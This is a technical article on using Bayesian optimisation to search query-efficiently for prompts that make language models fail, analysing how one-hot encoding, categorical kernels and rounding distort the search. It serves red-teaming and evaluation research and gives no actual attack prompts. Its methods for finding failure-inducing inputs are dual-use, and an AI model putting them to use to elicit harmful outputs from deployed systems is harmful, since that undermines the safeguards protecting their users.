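# Black-box search for failure-inducing inputs: what one-hot encoding and rounding do to Bayesian optimisation in red-teaming

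## Finding model failures with a limited number of queries

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find inputs that make it fail. A failure may be an insult from a chatbot, a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem or an indecent picture from an image generator. Many red-teamers work in a black-box setting, where they can send inputs to the system and see its outputs but not its parameters. Each query takes time or money, so they benefit from choosing inputs carefully. Bayesian optimisation is one family of methods for this, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next input.

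Bayesian optimisation was developed on problems with continuous inputs, such as temperatures and pressures, but prompts consist of discrete words. Much software handles this by writing discrete choices as numbers, letting the numbers vary continuously during the search, and rounding them back to valid choices. This may cause the red-teamer to miss some failures, and it is not obvious how many.

### Red-teaming as a search problem

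Call the model under test the *target model*. The red-teamer sends it an input $u$, it produces an output, and a *judge* turns that output into a score $f(u)$, higher for worse behaviour. The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or another language model. An input counts as a failure if its score reaches some threshold $\lambda$, and all such inputs together form the *failure set*:

$$F = \{u : f(u) \ge \lambda\}$$

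The number of inputs that the red-teamer may try on the target model is the *query budget*.

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly this set-up. One of its target models is the conversational model BlenderBot-3B. A classifier rates the offensiveness of each reply between −1 and 1, and any score above 0 counts as a failure. The main experiment has a budget of 20,000 queries. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses a far smaller budget of 100 tests per run against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scores each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.

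Time and money limit the number of queries. Huang and colleagues point out that a single output can take seconds to generate, and that judging it means paying for a human rater or a second large model. A full evaluation across several models and datasets can take several days and cost thousands of dollars, and development teams repeat such evaluations after even minor changes.

Testing everything is out of the question. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is ordinary. An attacker who controls only six token positions can therefore write

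$$50{,}000^6 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{28}$$

different inputs. At a million queries per second, trying them all would take about 500 trillion years. A budget of 20,000 queries covers roughly one part in $10^{24}$ of the space.

Random sampling does better than this fraction suggests, because its success depends on how common failures are, not on how many inputs exist. A hundred random tests will find about twenty failures if one input in five fails, but will find none 99% of the time if only one in 10,000 does. According to *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), manual red-teaming explores a small, hard-to-reproduce slice of the possible prompts, and fixed benchmarks may miss failures specific to one model. The paper proposes treating red-teaming as a search with an explicit budget, in which earlier results guide later tests.

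### The Bayesian optimisation loop

For earlier results to be of any use, the scores of different inputs must have something to do with each other. If a prompt about medicine in an urgent tone produces a bad answer, a similar prompt is worth a look. Bayesian optimisation turns this hunch into a procedure:

1. Test a few inputs, usually chosen at random, and record their scores.
2. Fit a statistical model to all the scores recorded so far.
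3. Use the model to rate how useful it would be to test each possible input next, and find the input with the highest rating.
4. Send that input to the target model and have the judge score the output.
5. Add the result to the record and go back to step 2, until the query budget runs out.

The statistical model in step 2 is usually a *Gaussian process*, a probability model over functions that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every input, tested or not. The rating rule in step 3 is the *acquisition function*. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, describe it as balancing exploitation (testing where the model predicts success) and exploration (testing where the model is still uncertain).

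A Gaussian process treats the scores of any finite collection of inputs as draws from a joint normal distribution. The correlations in that distribution come from the *kernel*, a function $k(u, u')$ that sets how strongly the scores of two inputs are expected to agree. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(u, u') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $r$ is the distance between the two inputs, $s^2$ sets how widely scores vary overall, and $\ell$ is the *length-scale*, which sets how fast expected agreement falls with distance. Two inputs one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at two length-scales it is down to 0.14. The formula needs a distance, and a distance needs coordinates. This is where prompts begin to cause trouble.

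Suppose the red-teamer has tested $n$ inputs and collected their scores in a list $\mathbf{y}$. The Gaussian process then gives any input $u$ a posterior mean and a posterior variance, "posterior" meaning after taking the tests into account. With a prior mean of zero, which one can arrange by subtracting a constant from the scores, Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Dealing with Categorical and Integer-valued Variables in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, give them as

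$$\mu(u) = \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_0^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$\sigma^2(u) = k(u,u) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_0^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds the kernel values between $u$ and each tested input, $\mathbf{K}$ holds the kernel values among the tested inputs, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the noise in the scores. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores, usually with the most weight on inputs close to $u$. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks as tests accumulate nearby. Once $s$, $\ell$ and $\sigma_0$ are fixed, the variance at $u$ depends only on the recorded locations of the tests, not on their scores. If a test is recorded at the wrong location, the variance shrinks around that location rather than around the input that was actually tested.

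Fitting the model in step 2 means choosing $s$, $\ell$ and $\sigma_0$, typically the values that make the observed scores most probable. The formulas also assume normally distributed noise, which poorly describes a judge that returns only "failure" or "no failure". Huang and colleagues keep this assumption because it allows exact calculations. When they tried a version built for yes-or-no data on the related task of estimating a model's overall error rate, it often did worse, though they say a firm conclusion needs more work.

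### Choosing the next test

The most common acquisition function is *expected improvement*. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, derives it from a thought experiment. Let $f^*$ be the best score so far, which for a red-teamer is the worst behaviour so far, and suppose that one test remains. Testing $u$ improves on the record by $f(u) - f^*$ if that number is positive, and by nothing otherwise. Nobody knows $f(u)$ in advance, but the Gaussian process supplies a normal distribution for it, and the average improvement under that distribution has a closed form:

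$$\mathrm{EI}(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(f(u) - f^*, 0)\right] = (\mu(u) - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(u)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(u) - f^*}{\sigma(u)}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. The formula holds when $\sigma(u) > 0$. At an input that the red-teamer has already tested without noise, both $\sigma(u)$ and the expected improvement are zero. Some implementations subtract a small margin from $\mu(u) - f^*$, as *oneTwin* (2026) does in a system that simulates radio networks.

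A small example shows how expected improvement balances a high mean against high uncertainty. Suppose the kernel has $s^2 = 1$, there is no noise, and the only test so far scored 0.6. An untested input whose correlation with the tested one is 0.8 has a posterior mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.6, which gives an expected improvement of 0.184. An input with correlation 0.2 has a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.98, and its expected improvement is slightly higher, at 0.197. An input with no correlation to the tested one gets 0.169. Of these three, the loop would therefore test the input with correlation 0.2 rather than the close neighbour of a fairly bad prompt or the unrelated prompt. This ranking depends on the correlations, which are determined by the inputs' coordinates.

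Expected improvement is a rule for finding the single worst input, but a red-teamer usually wants many different inputs that cause failures, so red-teaming systems modify the rule to find them.

There is good evidence that a model of past scores saves queries. Lee and colleagues report that, within 20,000 queries on one large collection of machine-written prompts, their method found more than three times as many failures in BlenderBot-3B as the baseline methods did, and the failures were more varied. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one version of the method found failures in 48% of its tests on questions that need implicit reasoning, against 17% for random choice from the same pool. On school mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%. Their Gaussian process starts from earlier evaluation results, so these margins overstate what a search from scratch would gain. Both teams' searches select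 or edit actual texts, so they never have to round a made-up point to a real prompt.

### A template with three slots

Consider a red-teamer who builds prompts from a template. The template has three *slots*, positions that each take one value from a fixed list:

| Slot | Kind | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | categorical | formal, friendly, urgent |
| Topic | categorical | medicine, law, finance, travel |
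| Number of worked examples | integer | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The worked examples are sample questions with answers, placed before the real question. The number of examples can be used directly as a coordinate because it has a natural order and distance. For instance, three examples are closer to four than to zero. Tones have no such order, so numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would place "friendly" halfway between "formal" and "urgent" only because of the order in which they were listed.

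The usual way out is *one-hot encoding*, which writes one of $C$ categories as $C$ numbers, a single one and the rest zeros. "Formal" becomes (1, 0, 0), "friendly" (0, 1, 0) and "urgent" (0, 0, 1). The input with an urgent tone, the topic finance and three worked examples then reads

$$(\underbrace{0, 0, 1}_{\text{tone}},\ \underbrace{0, 0, 1, 0}_{\text{topic}},\ \underbrace{3}_{\text{examples}})$$

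Three slots have become eight coordinates, and the kernel can now compute distances between prompts.

This template allows only 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 prompts, so step 3 of the loop can simply compute the expected improvement of all 72 and choose the prompt with the largest value. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends this approach for laboratory recipes when there are few valid combinations. Calculating expected improvement takes little computation and no queries to the target model, because it depends only on the Gaussian process.

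Larger templates allow too many prompts to evaluate the acquisition function on every one. Ten slots with twenty options each allow about $10^{13}$ prompts, and a computer that rated a million of them per second would need about four months to choose one test. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that maximising the acquisition function is itself a combinatorial problem when inputs are integers or categories.

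### Relaxation and rounding

Maximising expected improvement is quick for continuous inputs because software can follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the coordinates raise expected improvement fastest. The optimiser moves in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, usually from several starting points. Frazier recommends L-BFGS-B, a standard method of this kind. Such methods need coordinates that can change by small amounts, which a choice between "formal" and "urgent" does not allow.

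*Relaxation* supplies the missing room. While the search runs, every one-hot coordinate may take any value between 0 and 1, and the number of worked examples may be any real number from −0.5 up to 5.5. The optimiser can now climb freely, and it may stop at a point such as

$$(0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.6,\quad 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.7,\ 0.1,\quad 2.6)$$

No prompt corresponds to this point, because it would have to be partly friendly, slightly more urgent than friendly, and contain 2.6 examples. *Rounding* turns the point into a prompt that the red-teamer can send. It changes the largest number in each one-hot block to 1 and the others to 0, and moves the integer coordinate to the nearest whole number. The result is the prompt written out above, which is urgent, is about finance and has three examples.

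In *Bayesian Optimization over Discrete and Mixed Spaces via Probabilistic Reparameterization*, Daulton, Balandat and colleagues (2022) describe one-hot encoding, relaxing and then rounding as a simple and widely used method, and they find it in several popular packages. Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato describe it as the method used in Spearmint, an earlier package. A more recent example is Ax, an experimentation platform that Meta uses at scale, as Olson, Santorella and colleagues (2025) report in *Ax*. Meta's *Source code for ax.modelbridge.transforms.one_hot* turns a slot with three or more categories into one real-valued coordinate per category, each between 0 and 1. In its documentation's example, options a, b and c have the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, which round to b. The code can also choose an option at random with probability proportional to its value, which gives b a probability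 of 0.4/0.9.

A search can use one-hot encoding without relaxing the categories to continuous values. *SMOG* (2026) one-hot encodes its categories but draws 16,384 candidates at random from the valid combinations and picks the best, so every candidate has exactly one tone. BoTorch, Meta's library for Bayesian optimisation, uses both approaches. Meta's *Source code for botorch.optim.optimize_mixed* searches categorical slots by swapping one value at a time, but it relaxes and rounds any ordered slot with more than 20 values. By default, it also usually takes its starting points from a relaxed search. A red-teamer who uses standard software may therefore be relaxing and rounding without having chosen to.

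The template has 72 real prompts, but the relaxed space around them is a continuous region in eight dimensions, and almost none of its points can be tested. Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato observe that a standard Gaussian process does not distinguish valid points from invalid ones when it makes predictions. Expected improvement can therefore be highest at a point that is not a prompt. The consequences depend on whether the software rounds after the search, only inside the test, or already in the kernel. Daulton and colleagues add that the theoretical guarantees of Bayesian optimisation assume each test is run at the true maximiser of the acquisition function, which a rounded point may not be. These problems may keep the search from finding failures, but their effect is hard to measure.

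## What one-hot encoding tells the model about similarity

We can calculate exactly how a standard kernel treats one-hot coordinates at the points that correspond to real prompts, and the result is simpler than the eight dimensions might suggest.

### Distance counts mismatched slots

Take two prompts from the template that are both about finance and both have three worked examples, but one is urgent and the other friendly. Their tone blocks are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). These differ by 1 in two coordinates, so the squared distance between the prompts is 1² + 1² = 2. Any other pair of tones would also give 2, and so would any pair of topics. For inputs made up entirely of categorical slots, the squared distance is therefore

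$$r^2 = 2h,$$

where $h$ is the number of slots in which the two inputs differ, called the *Hamming distance*. Doumont, Picheny and colleagues (2025), in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked*, use this identity to show that many kernels for categorical problems are close relatives. Substituting it into the squared-exponential kernel gives

$$k(u, u') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{2h}{2\ell^2}\right) = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{h}{\ell^2}\right).$$

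Each mismatched slot multiplies the correlation by the same factor, $\exp(-1/\ell^2)$. With a length-scale of about 2.1, this factor is about 0.8, so prompts that differ in one, two or three slots have correlations of about 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. *Contextual Decision Making* (2026) describes the same effect one coordinate at a time, with each differing 0/1 coordinate reducing the correlation by a fixed factor. Changing a category flips two coordinates, so each mismatched slot applies that per-coordinate factor twice.

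Little here is specific to the squared-exponential formula. Any kernel that depends only on distance becomes a function of $h$ at valid inputs, and Doumont and colleagues prove that this function is always a legitimate kernel.

The model therefore starts with very little information. In the larger template, with ten slots of twenty options each, the expected improvement of a prompt after a single test depends only on how many slots it shares with the tested one, so it takes at most eleven values. About 60% of prompts differ from the tested one in every slot, and these all have the same expected improvement. Further tests break up these ties, but each adds only a count of mismatches. In *Bayesian Optimisation for Mixed-Variable Inputs using Value Proposals*, Zuo, Dezfouli and colleagues (2022) likewise criticise one-hot encoding because it gives all pairs of categories equal covariance, whether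 or not they are related, and leaves the acquisition function with large flat areas.

### Where the continuity objection holds

A more common complaint is about continuity. Ru, Alvi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bayesian Optimisation over Multiple Continuous and Categorical Inputs* that the usual kernels assume a continuous and differentiable function, whereas a function of one-hot inputs is defined on only a small part of the space. Their method, CoCaBO, is designed for problems that mix continuous and categorical inputs.

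The kernel's smoothness assumption is not a problem at the valid inputs. For the template's 72 prompts, a Gaussian process uses the kernel only to fill in a 72 × 72 table of covariances. The scores cannot violate continuity, because a smooth function can pass through any finite set of points. Since the 72 points are all distinct, the squared-exponential kernel gives every list of 72 scores some probability density, including lists in which changing a single word turns a harmless prompt into a failure. Such lists are improbable if the fitted length-scale is too long, but a shorter length-scale corrects this.

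Ru and colleagues' kernel for categories is a constant times the fraction of slots that match, which is $1 - h/c$ for $c$ slots and Hamming distance $h$. They derive it by giving each slot its own squared-exponential kernel, shrinking the length-scale to zero and averaging over the slots. At valid inputs, this kernel and the one-hot kernel both depend only on Hamming distance, but theirs falls linearly as mismatches accumulate, while the one-hot kernel falls by a constant factor with each mismatch. Their kernel predicted better than one-hot encoding in most of their tests. Avoiding a discontinuity at the valid inputs cannot explain this, because the one-hot kernel has no discontinuity there.

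The objection is right about points between the valid inputs. Suppose the length-scale is 1 and the search proposes the tone block (0.6, 0.4, 0), with every other slot unchanged. Its squared distance is 0.32 from "formal" and 0.72 from "friendly", so the kernel gives correlations of 0.85 and 0.70. But the point rounds to "formal", and testing it would return exactly the formal prompt's score, so the correlations should be 1 and 0.37. The kernel models the score as changing gradually from one tone to the other, but with rounding the score stays constant until the halfway point, where it jumps.

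The problem therefore comes from the relaxation, not the encoding. A search that one-hot encodes its categories but rates only real combinations, as SMOG does, does not have this problem. Ru and colleagues' point that one-hot encoding adds many dimensions and makes the acquisition function harder to maximise also applies mainly to relaxed searches. Ten slots with twenty options each become 200 coordinates, which greatly affects an optimiser that moves through all 200 but hardly affects one that swaps words.

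### One length-scale per category

So far all coordinates have shared one length-scale. Gaussian process software often fits a separate length-scale for each coordinate, so that it can discount inputs that turn out not to matter. With one-hot encoding, this gives every category its own length-scale, which lets the model learn which words resemble each other, but only to a limited extent.

Consider a single slot, with everything else in the prompt held fixed and $s^2 = 1$. Two different options $i$ and $j$ differ by 1 in coordinate $i$ and by 1 in coordinate $j$, so their similarity is

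$$k_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\ell_i^2} - \frac{1}{2\ell_j^2}\right) = q_i q_j, \qquad q_i = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\ell_i^2}\right).$$

Each $q_i$ lies between 0 and 1. An option's similarity to itself is 1, so the whole table of similarities is

$$\mathbf{K} = \mathrm{diag}(1 - q_i^2) + \mathbf{q}\mathbf{q}^{\top},$$

a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank one, meaning one whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Carpintero Perez, Da Veiga and Garnier (2025), in *A reproducible comparative study of categorical kernels for Gaussian process regression*, give this formula as evidence that one-hot encoding can represent few patterns of similarity. A slot with 20 options has 190 pairs, and 20 numbers have to account for all of them.

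Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *A Latent Variable Approach to Gaussian Process Modeling*, describe a pattern that the formula cannot fit. For example, a slot in a prompt template might have the options "doctor", "physician", "lawyer" and "attorney", numbered 1 to 4. Suppose that the target model responds almost identically to the two words in each pair, but that the red-teamer can learn nothing about its responses to one pair from its responses to the other. The right similarities would then be perhaps 0.9 within each pair and close to 0 between the pairs.

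If $q_1 q_2 = 0.9$ and neither factor can reach 1, then both must exceed 0.9. The same applies to $q_3$ and $q_4$. Every similarity across the pairs, such as $q_1 q_3$, must then exceed 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The position is even worse than this bound suggests, because

$$(q_1 q_3)(q_2 q_4) = (q_1 q_2)(q_3 q_4) = 0.81,$$

and likewise for $(q_1 q_4)(q_2 q_3)$. The geometric mean of the four similarities across the pairs is therefore exactly 0.9. On average, the model has to treat a doctor as being as close to a lawyer as to a physician.

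This affects the predictions. Suppose "doctor" has scored 1 and "lawyer" 0, with a prior mean of 0 and no noise. With similarities of 0.9 within the pairs and 0.05 across them, a Gaussian process predicts 0.90 for "physician" and 0.005 for "attorney". If all four words have $q = \sqrt{0.9}$, it predicts 0.47 for both. Other values of $q$ help little, because the posterior mean for each untested option is the same number multiplied by that option's $q$. The model can rank "physician" above "attorney" only by making $q_2$ larger than $q_4$, which would also make "physician" more similar to "lawyer".

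Two more tests are enough to answer the question when the slot has four words, but testing every word in a slot with hundreds could use up a small query budget. The model was meant to make that unnecessary.

Separate length-scales can still represent one pair of synonyms alongside two unrelated words, which a single shared length-scale cannot. With $q$ values of 0.95, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1, the synonyms have a similarity of 0.90 and all other pairs are below 0.1. However, separate length-scales cannot represent two distinct groups of similar words.

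Zhang and colleagues say that the difficulty begins at four options, and that with up to three the formula restricts little beyond ruling out negative similarities. This seems to overstate the formula's flexibility slightly. Suppose "polite" has a similarity of 0.9 to both "formal" and "friendly", which have a similarity of 0.7 to each other. These correlations are valid, but by the argument above, "formal" and "friendly" would each need a $q$ of more than 0.9, which would make their similarity more than 0.81.

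### Kernels that can group words

A simpler choice is one length-scale per slot, shared by all the options in it. A mismatch in slot $i$ then multiplies the correlation by a factor $\rho_i$. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) uses such a kernel, based on a weighted Hamming distance, and notes that it is equivalent to one-hot encoding with shared length-scales. Fitting the kernel can show that the topic matters a great deal and the tone hardly at all, for example with factors of 0.2 and 0.95. Within a slot, however, the kernel treats all mismatches alike, a pattern statisticians call *compound symmetry*. *Surrogate-based categorical neighborhoods for mixed-variable blackbox optimization* (Audet, Diouane and colleagues, 2026) points out that a distance that only counts mismatches cannot determine whether green or blue is closer to red.

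Some kernels that look more sophisticated turn out to be the same thing. COMBO, a well-known method for categorical problems, represents each slot as a graph with one node per option and a link between every two nodes. Its *diffusion kernel* measures similarity by how heat placed on one node would spread to the others over a time $\beta$. Because every node is linked to every other, heat reaches all the other options equally. For a slot with $C$ options, the similarity of any two different ones is

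$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\beta C}}{1 + (C-1)e^{-\beta C}},$$

which is 0.61 for the template's four topics if $\beta = 0.5$. With a separate $\beta$ for each slot, this is just another way to write one length-scale per slot. Doumont and colleagues prove the equivalence, and in their experiments the kernels performed almost identically. Carpintero Perez and colleagues also note that the diffusion kernel reduces to compound symmetry, and say that earlier work never mentioned it.

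To represent the two pairs of synonyms, a kernel needs some way to put particular words close together. Zhang and colleagues do this with *latent variables*, which are coordinates that nobody observes and that the software fits to the scores. Each option $i$ gets a point $\mathbf{z}_i$ in a plane, and similarity falls with the distance between points:

$$k_{ij} = \exp\left(-\lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j \rVert^2\right).$$

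The four professions fit easily on a line. Placing "doctor", "physician", "lawyer" and "attorney" at 0, 0.32, 2.05 and 2.37 gives similarities of 0.9 within each pair of synonyms and at most 0.05 between the pairs.

*A General Framework For Modeling Gaussian Process with Qualitative and Quantitative Factors* (Deng and Wu, 2026) treats one-hot encoding as a member of the same family, with the options' positions fixed in advance. Every option is at distance $\sqrt{2}$ from every other. On this view, one-hot encoding is a neutral starting assumption about similarity that no amount of data can change.

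A two-dimensional latent-variable encoding cannot represent four options that are all moderately and equally similar, because four points in a plane cannot all be equally far apart. One-hot encoding can represent them with a single number. Zhang and colleagues argue that two dimensions are usually enough because categories tend to act through a few underlying quantities. In one of their examples, the shape of a beam's cross-section affects how far the beam bends only through one number, its moment of inertia. It is less clear that the words in a prompt affect a language model so simply.

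*Nested kernels*, also called group kernels, sort the options into groups and allow different similarities within and between them. With the four professions in two groups, the table could be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This requires knowing the groups. When they are unknown, Carpintero Perez and colleagues propose clustering the options by the mean and standard deviation of each option's scores, which works only after every option has been tested a few times. A red-teamer could instead take groups from a thesaurus, but words with similar meanings may not have similar effects on the target model.

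The most flexible approach fits a separate similarity for every pair, subject to the condition that the whole table remains a valid covariance matrix. It can also represent negative similarities, where a high score for one option makes a low score for another more likely. Deng and Wu point out that squared-exponential kernels on latent variables cannot do this, and the same is true of one-hot encoding. The price is the number of parameters:

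| Kernel for one slot with $C$ options | Numbers to fit | With 20 options | Can it represent two separate synonym pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One length-scale per slot, or diffusion on a complete graph | 1 | 1 | No |
| One length-scale per category | $C$ | 20 | No |
| Latent variables in a plane | $2C - 3$ | 37 | Yes |
| Simplest nested kernel with $G$ groups | $G + 2$, including variances | 12 for ten groups | Yes, if the groups are right |
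| One similarity per pair | $C(C-1)/2$ | 190 | Yes |

Huang and colleagues allowed 100 tests per run, fewer than the 190 pairwise similarities in a single 20-option slot. With so few tests, compound symmetry may be a sensible choice even though it is wrong about some pairs of words.

### When numbers make good coordinates

One-hot encoding the number of worked examples would throw useful information away, since two examples would be as far from three as from zero.

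Doumont and colleagues describe options that fall between counts and categories, such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe", whose order is known but whose distances are not. For these they suggest a diffusion kernel on a chain that links each option only to its immediate neighbours. Deng and Wu would instead constrain the latent positions to follow the order.

A count still needs a sensible scale if it shares a length-scale with one-hot coordinates. Going from zero worked examples to five adds 25 to the squared distance, while changing the tone adds 2. The model would then treat the number of examples as far more important than the tone, only because of the units. If the count is divided by 5, its full range adds only 1, and the tone becomes the more important of the two. Giving the count its own length-scale allows its importance to be estimated from the scores.

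Integer coding works badly when the numbers are only names. Language models identify each token in their vocabulary by a number that depends on how someone built the vocabulary. The number may be related to how common the token is, but it has little to do with what the token means. Using it as a coordinate would reduce six token positions from 300,000 coordinates to six, but similarity would then depend on the numbering. With a length-scale of 1,000, tokens 5,000 and 5,001 have a correlation of almost 1 even if one is a piece of a surname and the other a punctuation mark, while two synonyms at 5,000 and 35,000 have a correlation of almost 0.

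Fitting the length-scale does not fix this integer coding. If neighbouring numbers have unrelated scores, the best fit shrinks the length-scale until the model treats all tokens as unrelated. A test with one token in a given position then provides no information about prompts with a different token there, even if the prompts agree everywhere else. One-hot encoding with a moderate length-scale at least lets prompts share information through their matching positions, and renumbering the vocabulary does not change its distances. To let synonyms share information as well, the red-teamer needs a kernel that either learns similarities from the scores or takes them from another source, such as the sentence embeddings some red-teaming systems use.

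## Where rounding separates the search from the inputs tested

Software can round a relaxed point to a real prompt at several stages of the search, and the choice of stage affects what the Gaussian process learns from each test.

### Three rules for rounding

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be a relaxed point and $T(\mathbf{x})$ the real prompt it rounds to. In *Dealing with Integer-valued Variables in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato (2017) set out three rules for integer inputs. Their 2018 paper extended these rules to categories.

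The simplest rule is *rounding after the search*, also called the naive approach. The software finds the relaxed point $\mathbf{x}$ with the highest expected improvement, tests the prompt $T(\mathbf{x})$, and records the score at $T(\mathbf{x})$.

*Rounding at evaluation*, their basic approach, puts the rounding inside the function that runs the test. The search code passes $\mathbf{x}$ to this function and records the resulting score at $\mathbf{x}$.

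*Rounding in the kernel* is the method they recommend. It replaces the kernel $k$ with

$$k'(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') = k(T(\mathbf{x}), T(\mathbf{x}')).$$

Two points that round to the same prompt now have a distance of zero and a correlation of one, so the Gaussian process predicts the same score, with the same uncertainty, at both.

| Rule | Expected improvement calculated for | Prompt tested | Score recorded at |
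|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding after the search | $\mathbf{x}$ | $T(\mathbf{x})$ | $T(\mathbf{x})$ |
| Rounding at evaluation | $\mathbf{x}$ | $T(\mathbf{x})$ | $\mathbf{x}$ |
| Rounding in the kernel | $T(\mathbf{x})$ | $T(\mathbf{x})$ | $T(\mathbf{x})$, in effect |

Only rounding in the kernel uses the same point throughout. Rounding after the search calculates expected improvement at one point and records the result at another, so a test may leave the uncertainty at the original point unchanged. Rounding at evaluation records the score at the point the search selected, but the prompt that produced the score is at a different point.

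### A slot with nothing left to find

Suppose, for example, that the red-teamer varies only the tone slot of the template and has already tested all three tones without noise. "Formal" scored 0.5, "friendly" 0.4 and "urgent" 0. The kernel is squared-exponential with $s^2 = 1$ and a length-scale of 1, and the prior mean is zero. Testing any of the three real tones again would reveal nothing new, so the expected improvement is zero at each of them.

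It is not zero between them. The centre of the relaxed space, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), has a squared distance of 2/3 from each tone, which gives a correlation of $e^{-1/3} \approx 0.717$. The tones have a correlation of $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ with each other. Because the centre is equally far from all three, the posterior formulas reduce to

$$\mu = \frac{0.717 \times (0.5 + 0.4 + 0)}{1 + 2 \times 0.368} \approx 0.372, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{3 \times 0.717^2}{1 + 2 \times 0.368} \approx 0.113.$$

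The standard deviation is therefore 0.336. The best score so far is 0.5, so $z = (0.372 - 0.5)/0.336 \approx -0.383$ and

$$\mathrm{EI} \approx -0.128 \times 0.351 + 0.336 \times 0.371 \approx 0.079.$$

An optimiser would not stop at the centre, because expected improvement is higher elsewhere:

| Relaxed point | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the formal prompt | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
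| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.079 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.130 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.216 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.234 |

If each coordinate can range from 0 to 1, the maximum is at (1, 1, 0), which represents a prompt that is both completely formal and completely friendly. Rounding this point requires a rule for ties. Suppose the software picks the first tied option, "formal".

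With rounding after the search, the red-teamer sends the formal prompt again, gets 0.5 again, and records it at (1, 0, 0), which already has that score. The posterior does not change, so the expected improvement at (1, 1, 0) is still 0.234 and the search chooses the same point next time, possibly every time until the query budget runs out. Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato warn of this outcome. The search may escape if the optimiser stops at a lower peak or if refitting the length-scale moves the maximum, but a repeated score gives the fit very little new information.

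The problem is clearer if there is still something to find. Suppose an untested prompt on another topic has an expected improvement of 0.05, the highest of any real prompt. The search passes it over for a point that no prompt corresponds to. Even the centre has a higher expected improvement than this prompt. Storing old results would save the queries to the target model, but the search would still be stuck.

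Rounding often has a milder effect, leading to an untested prompt that is not the best choice. In an example from Daulton and colleagues, which uses a standard test function with one continuous and one yes-or-no input, the rounded point has 86% of the expected improvement of the best valid point.

Latent variables can cause the same overestimates and repeats as one-hot encoding, as Zhang, John and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Optimization for Mixed-Variable Problems in the Natural Sciences*. This can happen when the search moves freely through the latent space and then maps its choice back to a real option.

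### What happens when the score goes to the unrounded point

Under rounding at evaluation, the software records the repeated score of 0.5 at (1, 1, 0). The expected improvement there drops to zero, so this search does move on. But expected improvement is now highest at (1, 1, 1), where it is 0.186. The three coordinates are tied at that point, and the software again rounds it to "formal". The red-teamer has now tested the formal prompt three times, and other invalid points still have positive expected improvement.

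A repeated test can make an invalid point look better. If the software recorded the 0.5 at the centre instead, the predicted score at (1/2, 1/2, 0) would rise from 0.50 to 0.59 and the expected improvement there from 0.130 to 0.141, although no tone scores above 0.5.

Rounding at evaluation also means that the model ties a new score less closely to the prompt that produced it. Suppose the red-teamer has no data yet, and the first relaxed point is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). It rounds to "formal", and the formal prompt scores 1, but the software records that score at the relaxed point. The model then predicts 0.76 for the formal prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.65, and 0.69 for the untested friendly prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.72. The test has therefore affected the prediction for "friendly" almost as much as the one for "formal". If the software had recorded the score at (1, 0, 0),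 the model would have predicted 1 for "formal" and 0.37 for "friendly".

Points near a boundary cause the opposite problem. The kernel gives (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0.49, 0.51, 0) a correlation of 0.9996, but they round to different tones. If one tone scores 1 and the other 0, the difference is 35 times the standard deviation the model predicts for it. Refitting the model can accommodate this difference only with a much shorter length-scale or a lot of noise. A shorter length-scale makes each test less informative about other prompts, while more noise reduces the weight the model gives every score.

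### Rounding in the kernel and its flat regions

Rounding in the kernel fixes the problem in the worked example. Every point that rounds to "formal" has a correlation of 1 with the formal test, so its predicted score is 0.5 with no uncertainty. The same applies to the other two tones. Expected improvement is therefore zero throughout the slot, and the untested prompt with an expected improvement of 0.05 becomes the best choice.

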